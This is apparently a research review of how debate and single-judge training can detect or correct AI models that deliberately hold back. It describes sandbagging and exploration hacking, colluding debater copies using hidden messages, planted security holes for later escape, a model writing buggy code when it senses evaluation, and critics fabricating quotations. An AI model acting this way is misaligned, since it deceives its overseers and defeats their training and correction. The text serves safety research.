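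Jang and colleagues' instructions for grading model responses define exploration hacking by motive. A response counts as exploration hacking only if the model underperforms mainly to avoid changes to its weights. If the model underperforms because it considers the content dangerous, the response counts as sandbagging. This distinction is useful for studying why models hold back, but a grader can easily get a motive wrong. An exploration guarantee would cover both cases, because a critic that stays silent about a flaw loses the same reward whatever its motive.

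In the comments on the forum version posted by UK AISI, one author used this reasoning to answer a worry about *collusion*, in which the two debaters work together to deceive the judge. A debater that deliberately ignores a flaw could earn more by pointing it out. Evidence that a debater has little left to gain from trying other strategies is therefore some evidence that it isn't deliberately ignoring flaws. The author added that nobody yet knew whether the proposed ways of getting such evidence would work.

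An exploration guarantee should also be more informative in debate than with a single judge. In the illustration, a weakened answer lowers its proposer's reward by 0.10 with a lone judge and by 0.53 with a working critic. If the lone judge couldn't notice the weakness, the proposer would lose no reward and could pass a perfect test for missed reward while still holding back.

But the guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge would reject a true objection, the critic loses nothing by leaving it out. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this and say that exploration guarantees are much more useful when developers are confident in the reward.

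### Getting from an equilibrium to a trained model

Equilibrium arguments describe what optimal players would do, but don't show that training will produce such players. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should reliably converge to optimal play.

They also described how debate could fail without any deliberate holding back. Both debaters learn to be honest, and in the process learn to point out flaws. Once few lies remain, they lose the ability to expose them. One debater then goes back to lying and wins for a while. During that time, the other debater would look much like one that was staying silent on purpose.

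The gap remained seven years later. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) said that showing convergence essentially means blocking exploration hacking, and that researchers were "pretty far" from having the training methods and theory they would like for this. In its May 2025 research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team likewise asks for some reason to believe that a converged training run has also reached an equilibrium of the game.

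Buhl and colleagues call their safety case's lack of exploration guarantees "a major gap", and describe their belief that exploration hacking is the main obstacle as "mostly a hunch". They have no good evidence that training won't instead get stuck at a mediocre solution for ordinary reasons. They also assume that their system, which is only slightly superhuman, couldn't use knowledge of how training updates its weights to steer those updates.

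A commenter on the forum version raised a stronger objection. To guarantee that a model isn't holding anything back, developers would need it to reveal any secret they could check, even a long password it would never produce by chance. The commenter argued that getting a model to do this reliably is almost as hard as aligning it. The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, in which case developers would never see a clear plateau showing that training had reached the optimum.

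The objection seems right about a guarantee that covers every secret, but the safety case requires only an approximate equilibrium. Suppose a critic is hiding an objection that matters in one debate out of 1,000, and it loses 0.43 in reward each time it stays silent, as in the illustration. Its average reward falls by only 0.00043, which a developer might reasonably call negligible. The fourth claim is supposed to make such rare lapses tolerable, since a few mistakes aren't enough for sabotage. But this doesn't help a developer who needs to hear the hidden objection.

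Some arguments could stay hidden even in a perfect equilibrium. Irving and colleagues designed debate to follow a single line of argument, and a debater needs to expose only one flaw to win. If a plan has two fatal flaws, a critic that wins by pointing out one loses nothing by hiding the other. The judge would correctly reject the plan, but the developers might repair the first flaw and not learn about the second until a later debate made it worth mentioning.

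With current models, even a critic that is trying its best may not follow a flaw through a long exchange. Irving told 80,000 Hours that models' accuracy decays after a few turns of argument, while people can keep a debate going for hours. He also said that none of the oversight methods now in use definitely work at scale.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Debate has another well-known problem that can look like holding back. An *obfuscated argument* contains a flaw that neither debater can find, whereas a critic that is holding back can find the flaw but doesn't point it out.

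Irving described how this came up in experiments Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, where people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that sounded right. The honest debater might suspect the argument was wrong but couldn't say where, and the dishonest debater could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw ought to be able to point to it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example. A quick test can show that the product of two very large primes isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide all the smaller numbers into ranges, and assert for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these assertions is false, but neither can tell which.

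An honest critic that can't find the factor and a dishonest critic that is hiding it might both tell the judge, "There is a mistake somewhere, but I can't locate it." But an exploration guarantee wouldn't help the honest critic, because it has no better move available. That problem calls for different debate rules.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose such rules. One debater, the *prover*, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true. The prover can then earn reward only by identifying a wrong probability and saying whether it is too high or too low. If the flaw could be in any of 100 ranges, the estimator can assign each a 1% chance of containing it. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it can gain very little by challenging any of these estimates.

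The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in an earlier version's main theorem. Under the new rules, an honest estimator can counter obfuscated arguments without much more computing power than its opponent. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors about the smaller claims don't greatly change the conclusion. Some correct arguments aren't stable, so the method would reject them. Irving had said in the June interview that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

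This result also depends on the debaters playing almost optimally. The theorem promises correct answers on more than a $1 - 5\varepsilon$ share of questions if, among other conditions, both players come within $\alpha$ of their best possible payoffs, where

$$\alpha < \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of times the argument splits into smaller claims, and $\rho$ measures how sensitive its conclusions are to errors in those claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate $\rho = 4$ for the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. With $\rho = 4$, $d = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers, but only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.00004.

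On a similar payoff scale, the critic who was silent in one debate out of 1,000 gave up about ten times that much. Developers would also struggle to use average rewards to confirm that the debaters were this close to optimal. If each debate is a win or a loss, chance shifts the average over $n$ debates by about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so it would take more than 100 million debates to reduce the noise to 0.00004.

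## The view that debate is more exposed than a single judge

A debater that withholds a winning objection loses reward, but the loss only matters if training finds the better strategy. Brown, Kirch and colleagues suspected debate training might often fail to find it. After experiments with debaters made to hold back on health questions, they concluded that exploration hacking may be a more serious problem in debate than in standard reinforcement learning. They call this initial evidence because it comes from small models answering multiple-choice questions.

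### Reasons to expect trouble

The suspicion that debate is more exposed came from four features of debate. Developers want to use it for questions whose answers nobody can check directly. The judge is weaker than the debaters, who may learn to manipulate it. The debaters are rewarded only after a long exchange. And they may be copies of one model, which gives them a chance to hold back their best arguments against each other.

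But hard questions and weak judges also affect single-judge training. A lone judge will struggle too if nobody can check the answers, and Kenton and colleagues used the same weak judge for both of their methods. These two features make debate look worse than training on problems with an answer key. Debate differs from a single judge facing the same questions only in its long exchange and second debater.

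Some theoretical work suggests that a judge's errors do extra damage in debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem. In each round, the proposer picks one of two labels for a new case, both debaters argue, and the judge announces which label the arguments support. The debaters see only this verdict, not the correct label.

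Lechner and colleagues prove that for any number $d$ above 1, there are debate problems where the best deterministic learner makes at most $d$ mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gives $k$ wrong verdicts on these problems, every learner makes mistakes in proportion to $d \times k$. A learner that sees the labels directly can limit its mistakes to $k$ plus a term that grows only with the square root of $k$, so if 1% of labels are wrong, its error rate eventually falls to about 1%. In the debate problems, a judge that is wrong 1% of the time can keep the error rate at many times 1%, however long training lasts.

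These results are worst cases with honest learners, and they compare debate with someone who can label the cases directly, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. Lechner and colleagues also construct problems that rival debaters can't learn but cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. So rivalry can hinder learning even when no debater is hiding anything.

### A critic that keeps quiet

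A policy that withholds an argument from a single judge deprives the developers of that argument, but a critic that does so also deprives them of some of their ability to score other answers. Ryan Greenblatt raised this concern in 2025 in Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)*. A critic could give useful criticisms such a low probability that oversight relying on it becomes less helpful. Flawed answers would then win, and the proposer's training would reinforce them.

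Jang and colleagues describe a version in which several misaligned models all avoid raising valid counter-arguments against particular dangerous claims. They list this as future work and didn't test it.

A critic that holds back might leave the judge worse off than no critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for its answer and nobody replies. The tasks were code and logic problems with checkable answers. Debate helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two pairings, debate made no difference, and the judge's rate of checking fell by tens of percentage points when a critic was added.

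A critic that withholds its best objections is in effect a weaker critic, so it could turn a pairing where debate helps into one where it doesn't. In the earlier illustration, the lone judge notices a weakened answer 10% of the time. If a critic reports no problems and the judge checks half as well as a result, the judge will notice only 5% of the time. This is an extrapolation, since the study didn't examine critics that hold back.

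### The five stages

The five things that must happen before training corrects a behaviour come from a framework that Brown and colleagues developed to explain their results. They call these stages *opportunity* (training includes prompts on which the model would hold back), *execution failure* (the model sometimes departs from the behaviour), *reward change*, *policy update* and *generalisation* to other prompts.

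In debate, a model's opportunities to hold back depend partly on the other debater, because a critic can withhold an objection only after the proposer has written something objectionable. With a single judge, those opportunities depend only on the prompts. Under either method, training on prompts that seem to come from 2026 will never correct a model that holds back only when it believes the year is 2027 or later.

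Longer debates should produce more execution failures, which helps the developers. If a debater has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an execution failure on each turn, the chance of at least one is about 0.6% over six turns, against 0.1% for a single answer. A debater can also fail by holding back clumsily. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a debater endorses a wrong answer and justifies it by appealing to a mysterious protocol, so the judge penalises it. They warn that such penalties may teach a model to hide the behaviour better instead of stopping it.

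The number of slips isn't the only thing that matters, either. Jang and colleagues trained one model to choose the shortest option on multiple-choice biosecurity questions and another to choose any wrong option. They then rewarded both for correct answers. The second model's accuracy rose from 25%, chance level, to over 50%, while the first model's stayed flat. This happened even when the first model broke its rule 20% of the time and the second only 5%. Like always answering A, choosing the shortest option doesn't require working out the right answer.

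An opponent helps with the reward change only if its arguments can sway the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training critics using an answer key. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do it well. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too hard to sway or too noisy. A critic that stops holding back arguments could have the same difficulty.

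Finer-grained rewards help at this stage because a small slip is more likely to change the score. Brown and colleagues note that in Jang and colleagues' experiments, models resisted training less successfully on coding tasks with several tests per problem than on multiple-choice questions.

The long exchange matters most for the policy update, because when a six-turn debate ends in one reward, the algorithm can't easily attribute that reward to the turn that earned it. Kenton and colleagues reduce this problem by picking one turn at random and sampling several alternatives for it, with all earlier turns fixed. They continue the debate from each alternative to a verdict and train only the chosen turn. A critique that raises the hidden objection is then compared directly with critiques of the same answer that don't, although any later turns still add noise.

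The evidence on debate length is mixed. Brown and colleagues found that extra rounds slowed the recovery of debaters that were holding back. Kenton and colleagues found that adding a rebuttal kept the judge's verdicts more accurate and improved the proposer's answers when the judge was weakened by being stopped from reasoning at length. With their standard judge, the rebuttal did not help. Kenton and colleagues were studying reward hacking, so a longer debate could help a judge resist manipulation and still make holding back harder to train away.

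Failures of generalisation explained most of what Brown and colleagues saw. When they told debaters to hold back on health questions, improvement on other subjects largely stopped carrying over to health, an effect they call *generalisation splitting*. They attribute it to the model starting its reasoning on health questions with the instruction to hold back, which puts it in a situation that its training on other subjects didn't cover. This explanation doesn't depend on there being an opponent, so it could also apply to single-judge training.

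In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt considers the more hopeful possibility that correcting one instance of holding back might make the model try other things it had been suppressing, which training would then reinforce too. In Redwood's earlier experiments on models trained to perform badly without a password, reinforcement learning recovered the hidden abilities reasonably efficiently but not extremely so. Greenblatt counts this as some evidence against one correction quickly leading to many others.

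The table below separates arguments from test results.

| Stage | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Argument: depends only on the prompts | Argument: a critic also needs a flawed answer to criticise. Tested: a larger share of health questions sped up recovery on health |
| Execution failure | Tested, with an answer key instead of a judge: "choose the shortest option" survived training better than "choose a wrong option" | Argument: more turns bring more slips. Tested: debaters told to hold back often gave away their reasons |
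| Reward change | Argument: the judge may not notice that anything is missing | Argument: an opponent can make silence costly. Tested: weaker judges slowed recovery in a simplified one-round debate, but the choice of judge made little difference in full debates |
| Policy update | Argument: with one answer and one reward, credit is easier to assign | Argument: one reward has to cover many turns. Tested: extra rounds slowed recovery, but probably for other reasons as well |
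| Generalisation | Argument: splitting could happen without an opponent | Tested: improvement on other subjects largely stopped carrying over to health |

Only the test of debate length covers both debate and a single judge, because in its shortest version the proposer answered alone. The other results show that a stage can fail in debate, but not that it fails more often than with a single judge.

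### Debating each step

The worry about delayed rewards applies if developers add a debate only at the end of a task. Brown and colleagues point out that developers could instead use debate to give rewards more often. Their example is an AI agent that does research on its own and is rewarded if its method beats an existing one. The agent might take hundreds of actions before learning whether it succeeded. A debate after each stage, or even after each action, would give it feedback much sooner.

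Debating each action answers the objection about delay, but a project with 300 actions would need 1,200 turns of debate if each debate had four turns. The judge would also have to assess steps before anyone knows how the project will end, which may be harder than judging the result. And developers could have a single judge score every step too, so removing the delay doesn't make debate better than a single judge.

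### Two copies with a shared secret

With a single judge, the policy has no opponent to collude with. Suppose two debaters each defend an answer with a serious flaw, and each knows about the flaw in the other's answer. The following payoffs are invented, with A's reward first:

| | B stays silent | B speaks up |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| A speaks up | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

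Whatever B does, A earns 0.4 more by speaking up, and the same is true for B. Each suspect in the prisoner's dilemma also does better by informing on the other, but both get lighter sentences if neither talks than if both do. Two silent debaters earn exactly what two outspoken ones do, so any reason to stay silent has to come from outside the debate.

Brown and colleagues give the example of two debaters that both want to leave security holes in a company's code so that they or other AI agents can later escape through them. Copies of one model are more likely to share such an aim. They may also coordinate more easily, either through messages hidden in their arguments or, if each expects its copy to reach the same decision, without any messages. But if the debaters take their goals from their prompts, the two roles may have different goals and so no reason to collude.

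If A speaks up with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$, A's expected reward is

$$0.5 + 0.4(p - q)$$

In this symmetric example of self-play, $p$ and $q$ are equal, so the average reward is 0.5 whether the debaters never speak up or always do. Developers therefore don't get the warning that a low reward curve can give them with a single judge.

Kenton and colleagues encountered a harmless version of this problem. A steady win rate in self-play could mean that neither role was improving or that both were improving together. To find out which, they paired proposers and critics from different points in the training run. Pairing a silent debater with one that speaks up would expose the silence in the same way, because the silent one would earn only 0.1. But the developers would first need an opponent that isn't also staying silent.

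Silence doesn't show in the average, but a single lapse is strongly reinforced. If GRPO samples eight replies from A while B stays silent, and only one reply includes the argument A was holding back, that reply gets an advantage of +2.65. A single success alongside seven failures would get the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards.

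Brown and colleagues concede that collusion in self-play is fragile, because one debater's gain is the other's loss, which gives each a strong incentive to break the agreement. They therefore expect the outcome to depend heavily on whether either debater ever breaks it, unless training generalises in an unusual way.

Speaking up gains a debater 0.4 however rarely the debaters do it, but training can reinforce it only when one of them does. Under a plain policy-gradient update, the average push on the log-odds of speaking up is $0.4\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a debater speaks up. This is 0.1 when a debater speaks up half the time and about 0.0004 when it does so once in 1,000 debates. Two debaters that almost never break their collusion could therefore keep it up throughout training, while two that often break it would soon start attacking each other.

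Experiments so far suggest that debaters don't easily keep cooperating with each other. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. The reward had this effect even when a prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Brown and colleagues rejected collusion as an explanation for their results because their debaters agreed with each other less on health questions than on other subjects. But these models were following instructions, and a model with a strong aim of its own might be more disciplined about colluding.

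Empty debates don't prove collusion. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator, both starting from the same 1-billion-parameter model. These are the two roles in the debate rules designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. The debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or produced exchanges with no useful information, although the experimenters had tried to match the rewards to the theory. Results from such a small model are weak evidence about capable ones, but its debates could look like those of two models deliberately holding back against each other.

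The payoff table also assumes that the judge recognises a good objection. Suppose the debater who raises one receives 0.9 if the judge understands it but only 0.3 if the judge misunderstands it. If the other debater stays silent, raising the objection then increases the debater's expected reward only if the judge understands it more than a third of the time. Below that rate, training would discourage debaters from raising objections and make the silence more stable.

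A critic could also withhold its best objection while arguing hard about everything else, so the debate would look hostile even though the most important argument was missing. Some critics trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to complain about ambiguous wording, which occasionally earned part of the reward but rarely won most of the judge's votes. With the weakened judge, they often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. If such a bluff would earn 0.8 against a silent partner, the true objection would add only 0.1.

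Brown and colleagues suggest using more varied models as debaters, hiding details of each debater from the other, and monitoring their messages. These measures make a shared secret less likely, but a critic from outside may still be a poor one. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, separate critics with fixed weights did no better than a single judge. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

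## The view that good demonstrations matter more than the choice of method

A judge can only score what the policy writes, with or without an opponent. Redwood Research proposes getting some of the training material from other sources. If people or other models can write some good answers, developers can train the policy to imitate those answers, even if it would never have written one itself. Reinforcement learning can then continue from a better starting point.

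Julian Stastny, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt made this argument in two Redwood posts in 2025. They don't rank debate against a single judge, and developers can use demonstrations with either. But if the argument is right, the supply of good demonstrations may matter more than which method developers choose.

### Training on answers the policy didn't write

The usual name for training by imitation is *supervised fine-tuning*. The policy receives a prompt $s$ together with a demonstration $y^*$, and the training makes that demonstration more likely:

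$$\Delta\theta \propto \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid s)$$

This is the reinforcement learning update, except that the answer comes from the demonstrator instead of the policy and the weight $\Psi$ is always 1. The policy's chance of writing the answer no longer determines whether the answer is used in training.

The difference is largest for rare behaviour. In the earlier example of two silent debaters, the average push on the log-odds of speaking up was $0.4\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the debater's chance of speaking up. If we treat speaking up as a single yes-or-no choice, a demonstration of it gives a push of $1-p$.

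| Chance of speaking up | Average push from reinforcement learning | Push from one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000004 | nearly 1 |

A real objection is many words long, so the arithmetic is only a guide, but it shows why a few demonstrations could start an improvement that reinforcement learning would otherwise never begin. If imitation raised the chance of a withheld argument from one in a million to one in a hundred, the argument would appear about 46 times in 4,600 debates, which would give reinforcement learning examples to reinforce.

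Roger (2025), in *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, gives another reason for optimism. A model has considerable control over the words it writes, but the algorithm that adjusts its weights is a mathematical procedure that runs outside the model's reasoning. He adds that a sufficiently capable model might still interfere, perhaps by arranging its internal computation so that small changes to the weights have no useful effect.

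### What imitation secures

Redwood Research gives the example of a model that deliberately plays chess badly, which developers then train on grandmasters' moves. If the training works, the model will play at least as well as the grandmasters or its own best imitation of them, whichever is weaker.

If the model still plays worse than a grandmaster after training on the examples, it probably couldn't play at that level before. If it now plays like a grandmaster, it might still be hiding superhuman ability, because matching the examples didn't require it to play any better.

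Even the first inference has an exception, which Redwood Research credits to Fabien Roger. People and models may need different methods to do equally well. A model that fails to imitate human hackers might succeed by breaking the task into steps no human hacker would use. It could therefore hold back specifically where its own methods work best, and human examples would not reveal this.

Good examples can also be very hard to write. Current models often reason at length before answering, and a person can't easily write thousands of words of reasoning in a form that suits the model. Greenblatt suggests people could instead edit small parts of the model's own work or rate individual subtasks. If future models reason in internal activations instead of words, imitating human text may no longer be an option.

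### From password-locked models to deliberate strategies

In the first systematic tests, reported in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. They knew how much ability there was to recover because they could measure the models' performance with the password.

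For programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a worked solution.

The improvement also carried over between subjects. Roger reports that the locked model reached about 30% on mathematics problems after training on mathematics, and about 28% after training on programming alone. The improvement often carried over well even when each subject had its own password.

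Weak demonstrations recovered much less of the hidden ability. Examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below what they could do with the password, however many examples they saw. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, but its success depended on what the locked model had been trained to imitate. When it imitated a model that was very bad at mathematics, it found few correct solutions and improved less, and when it imitated random text, it didn't improve.

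One result suggests that these locks were rather fragile. On two of the four main tasks, training the locked model on a few examples from the weak model it was already imitating slightly improved its accuracy. The effect was much smaller than that of good demonstrations, but a lock that weakens under training on bad answers is a poor stand-in for a determined policy of holding back. In a toy task, models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to recover as models locked afterwards.

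Experiments by Jang and colleagues produced a different result for reinforcement learning. Their models could reason before answering, and they followed deliberate strategies for underperforming instead of imitating a weaker model. When there was a sign of a safety evaluation, one model wrote programs that ran without errors but contained logical bugs. It passed about 20% of tests with that sign present and about 65% without it. Reinforcement learning failed to restore the most thoroughly trained version of this model.

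Imitation still worked when Jang and colleagues trained the model on only the high-scoring solutions from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. After about 100 steps, the thoroughly trained version performed as well with the sign as without it. On biosecurity questions with a search tool, 10 steps of imitation raised another model's accuracy under evaluation from 80% to 98%.

These figures probably overstate how well imitation would work in practice. Jang and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check, since developers may not have full examples of good behaviour in the cases that worry them. A small model's solutions were good enough here because tests could pick out the successful ones. A judge that can't recognise a good argument couldn't filter demonstrations in the same way.

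### Weak supervisors

Ryd and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case, where the supervisors are much weaker than the model. They trained gpt-oss-120b, a large OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to underperform on olympiad mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. They then used the weaker supervisors to try to restore its performance.

Imitation alone fell short, and so did reinforcement learning alone. Combining the two worked, provided that the model couldn't tell training from deployment.

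The earlier arguments suggest why. A strong model trained to imitate a weak one is unlikely to perform much better than the weak one, as the password-locked models trained on Llama 7B's answers showed. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, but it fails if the model never produces better answers or the supervisor doesn't recognise them. Starting with imitation makes the model underperform less often, so its attempts include more good work for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

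This is the most relevant evidence for Redwood's view, because developers who need debate will usually be weaker than the model they are judging. The experiments show that demonstrations can matter a great deal when the supervisor is weak. But they had no debate condition, so we don't know whether an opponent would have made demonstrations more or less necessary. The models had also been trained to underperform, and a model with its own reasons for underperforming might be harder to change.

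### Why training has to look like deployment

A policy trained on demonstrations may stop holding back in general, or it may learn to perform well only on the kinds of prompts for which the developers have examples. Redwood Research hopes for the first outcome and worries about the second.

The second response is harder than it sounds, because the policy retains information from earlier training examples only through changes to its weights. To keep holding back elsewhere, it must recognise from each prompt whether the developers are likely to have a demonstration, possibly before it writes any reasoning. Recognising this is easier if the demonstrations are far below its ability or in a style it would never use. A model that is aware of its training might reason that the developers can't write good examples of a task, so it can keep underperforming on it.

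Roger advises drawing the training and evaluation prompts from the same source. If developers can get demonstrations in only some subjects, they should choose those subjects at random. If they have good solutions in programming but not in mathematics, a model with that information could hold back only in mathematics, and the encouraging transfer from programming to mathematics might not occur.

Debate makes this condition harder to meet for some turns than for others. In the set-up of Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's first turn can look like an ordinary request because it comes before the critic has written anything, but a critique or rebuttal looks like part of a debate. If developers use debate only during training, a model could learn to speak frankly as a critic and still withhold the same information from users. Continuing to run debates after deployment, as Buhl and colleagues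 propose in their safety case, would remove some of the difference between training and use. A single judge can stay out of sight, so the training prompt can be identical to a user's.

### Critics and planted flaws

Debate has one advantage for anyone who needs demonstrations. Developers may be unable to write the best possible answer to a hard question, but they can insert a mistake into a decent answer and describe the mistake, which gives them a good critique to train on.

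In Redwood Research's notes on countermeasures, Greenblatt's main proposal for critics is to train them aggressively to point out flaws that people have inserted or already know about. In a debate over an AI agent's action, these flaws should be in both the action and the other debater's arguments. Otherwise a critic might learn to report bad actions but not bad arguments for them.

The developers can train the critic to imitate the written explanation of a planted flaw, which deals with a critic that never raises such objections. They can also check the critic's own attempts against the explanation, which helps a judge who wouldn't otherwise have recognised the right objection.

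OpenAI used planted flaws on a large scale before the main concern was models holding back. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explain each one as if they had found it in a code review. The researchers asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers fitted a reward model to those rankings and used it to train the critic by reinforcement learning.

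Critics trained only on code without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests, on naturally occurring bugs as well as planted ones. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to look for, which made the reward model worse.

The training also carried over to other kinds of work. The researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, reviewers agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated such answers without the critic's help, they gave only 6% a similarly poor rating.

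But McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to spot. A critic that is holding back could exploit any such difference by reporting the flaws that look planted and ignoring the rest.

Models can fail in this way without trying to. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach small models to notice errors in their own reasoning on multiplication and Sudoku problems. They inserted errors into worked solutions and trained the models to announce and correct them. One model recognised 94% of the inserted errors on Sudoku but only 8% of those that arose naturally. Another model's recognition rate on multiplication fell from 83% to 20%.

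The training carried over poorly, even though the inserted errors weren't obviously unrealistic. On multiplication, the error generator could reproduce at least 95% of the sampled natural errors digit for digit. The models had about a billion parameters and learned to correct themselves by imitation alone, so larger critics trained by debate may do better. Developers should still test such critics on natural flaws before trusting their results on planted ones.

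Training models to write critiques also seems to require reinforcement learning in addition to imitation. In the password-locked experiments, GPT-4 broke its own correct programs and explained what it had broken. Training on those explanations quickly improved the locked critic, but left it well short of its performance with the password. Training on critiques from the unlocked version of the same model closed the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning had already made the unlocked critic better than its reference examples. *RefCritic* (2025) similarly found that imitation improved the critiques ordinary models wrote of mathematical solutions, but that reinforcement learning was needed to make them thorough.

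### Human arguments inside a debate

Stastny and Shlegeris also suggest that people with AI assistance could write and judge whole debates for the models to imitate, or that developers could insert human arguments into a debate between two models.

Suppose a proposer recommends a drug and the critic never mentions a dangerous interaction. The developers could replace the critic's turn with a doctor's objection and let the debate continue. The critic can learn to imitate the objection, and the proposer has to practise answering it.

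Sometimes the first few sentences of a demonstration may be enough. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) worked on mathematics problems that a model almost never solved by itself. Training the model to imitate human solutions tended to limit its later progress. The researchers instead put the opening of a human solution into the prompt, told the model to build on it, and rewarded correct answers. The model wrote the rest itself, so reinforcement learning could strengthen its own reasoning.

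The model also improved on the same problems without the hints. On a hard set of training problems, it solved about 10% more than with standard reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Adding easier problems without hints didn't help, because training mostly improved the model on problems it could already solve.

A developer could likewise give a critic the first line of an objection and reward it for finishing the argument, which takes less work than writing the full critique. However, Qu and colleagues were helping a model that was trying to solve the problem. A critic that is holding back could finish objections when given a hint and still withhold them otherwise. Developers would have to remove the hints and check whether it still raises objections.

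### Objections that no person could find

Demonstrations are least useful for criticisms that no person could have thought of. Greenblatt acknowledges that planted flaws may not draw out a criticism if the critic is very confident that no human would have found it. Some of these criticisms would still be easy to understand once made. For example, a critic might notice that two harmless-looking changes to a large program combine to open a security hole. A reviewer could confirm this in an hour but might never have looked for it.

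This is a serious limit because such criticisms are one of the main reasons to use debate. Developers can demonstrate the objections they need least help with, but they have to hope that the critic learns to raise the others too.

The critic takes some risk in relying on this distinction, because it has to guess which flaws people could find and may guess wrong. If it stays silent about a flaw it considers beyond human ability, but a person had planted that flaw, the developers have an example of the kind of objection the critic meant to hide and can train on it.

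### Whether one correction leads to others

Greenblatt's *cascade* hypothesis is that each such correction makes it harder to keep holding back, because the critic becomes more likely to raise its other hidden objections. To prevent this, the policy would have to accept the first correction while precisely distinguishing that objection from everything it would continue to hide.

Suppose a policy is hiding ten objections and initially lets one slip about once in 10,000 debates. If each correction leaves that rate unchanged, ten corrections take about 100,000 debates on average. If each correction doubles the rate, the average waits are 10,000, 5,000, 2,500 and so on, and all ten corrections take just under 20,000 debates. About half of those debates pass before the first slip, which a demonstration could supply at once.

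The doubling is invented, and the evidence for any cascade is weak. The good transfer between subjects in the password-locked experiments is encouraging, but those models may have learned something close to a single rule, to perform badly without the password. One correction could then undo most of the bad performance. A policy that hides different facts for different reasons might need a separate correction for each.

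A more direct test used examples of middling quality. If a few of them reduced a locked model's general tendency to underperform, its accuracy should have briefly risen above that of the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this only in mathematics, with one set of examples, and the effect was small.

They also tried reinforcement learning after a little imitation of middling examples. This often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. A cascade would explain that result, but so would imitation simply giving the model a better starting point. Greenblatt calls these results inconclusive in the later notes.

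Roger also points out that the locked models had already been trained to give good answers when they saw the password. But the kind of model that worries him, such as one hiding a new hacking method, might have worked out the method by general reasoning, with no example of it in its training. He suggests testing something in between, such as a model that is good at mathematics and at Welsh but has learned to do badly at mathematics in Welsh. To do well at it, the model would have to combine two abilities in a way that training had never rewarded.

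### Using several different models

When people can't write a demonstration, another model might be able to. Redwood Research proposes training several different models together, each on the best attempt that any of them makes. An argument would stay hidden only if every model that knew it avoided using it. If one model used it, the others would learn from that attempt, and they would all have to agree again on what to hide.

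Using several models should work best when they don't know which approach is best. Suppose each picks one of ten approaches at random and sticks to it. The chance that at least one has picked the best approach is 10% with one model, 27% with three, and 65% with ten. It helps much less with a secret that all the models recognise and want to keep, or one that only a single model knows.

Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, built a system of this kind for ordinary models on tasks with checkable answers. In one version, a model trains on another model's solution only when all its own attempts have failed and the other has succeeded. They compared this version with pooling all the models' attempts and with sharing only their rewards, and found that it gave the best balance between stable training and access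 to new solutions.

That rule would miss many withheld arguments. A debater that argues competently but leaves out one important fact will still win some of its debates, so it wouldn't count as a failure. Developers would need to compare the models' arguments even when all of them score well, and the judge would have to recognise which one contained something new.

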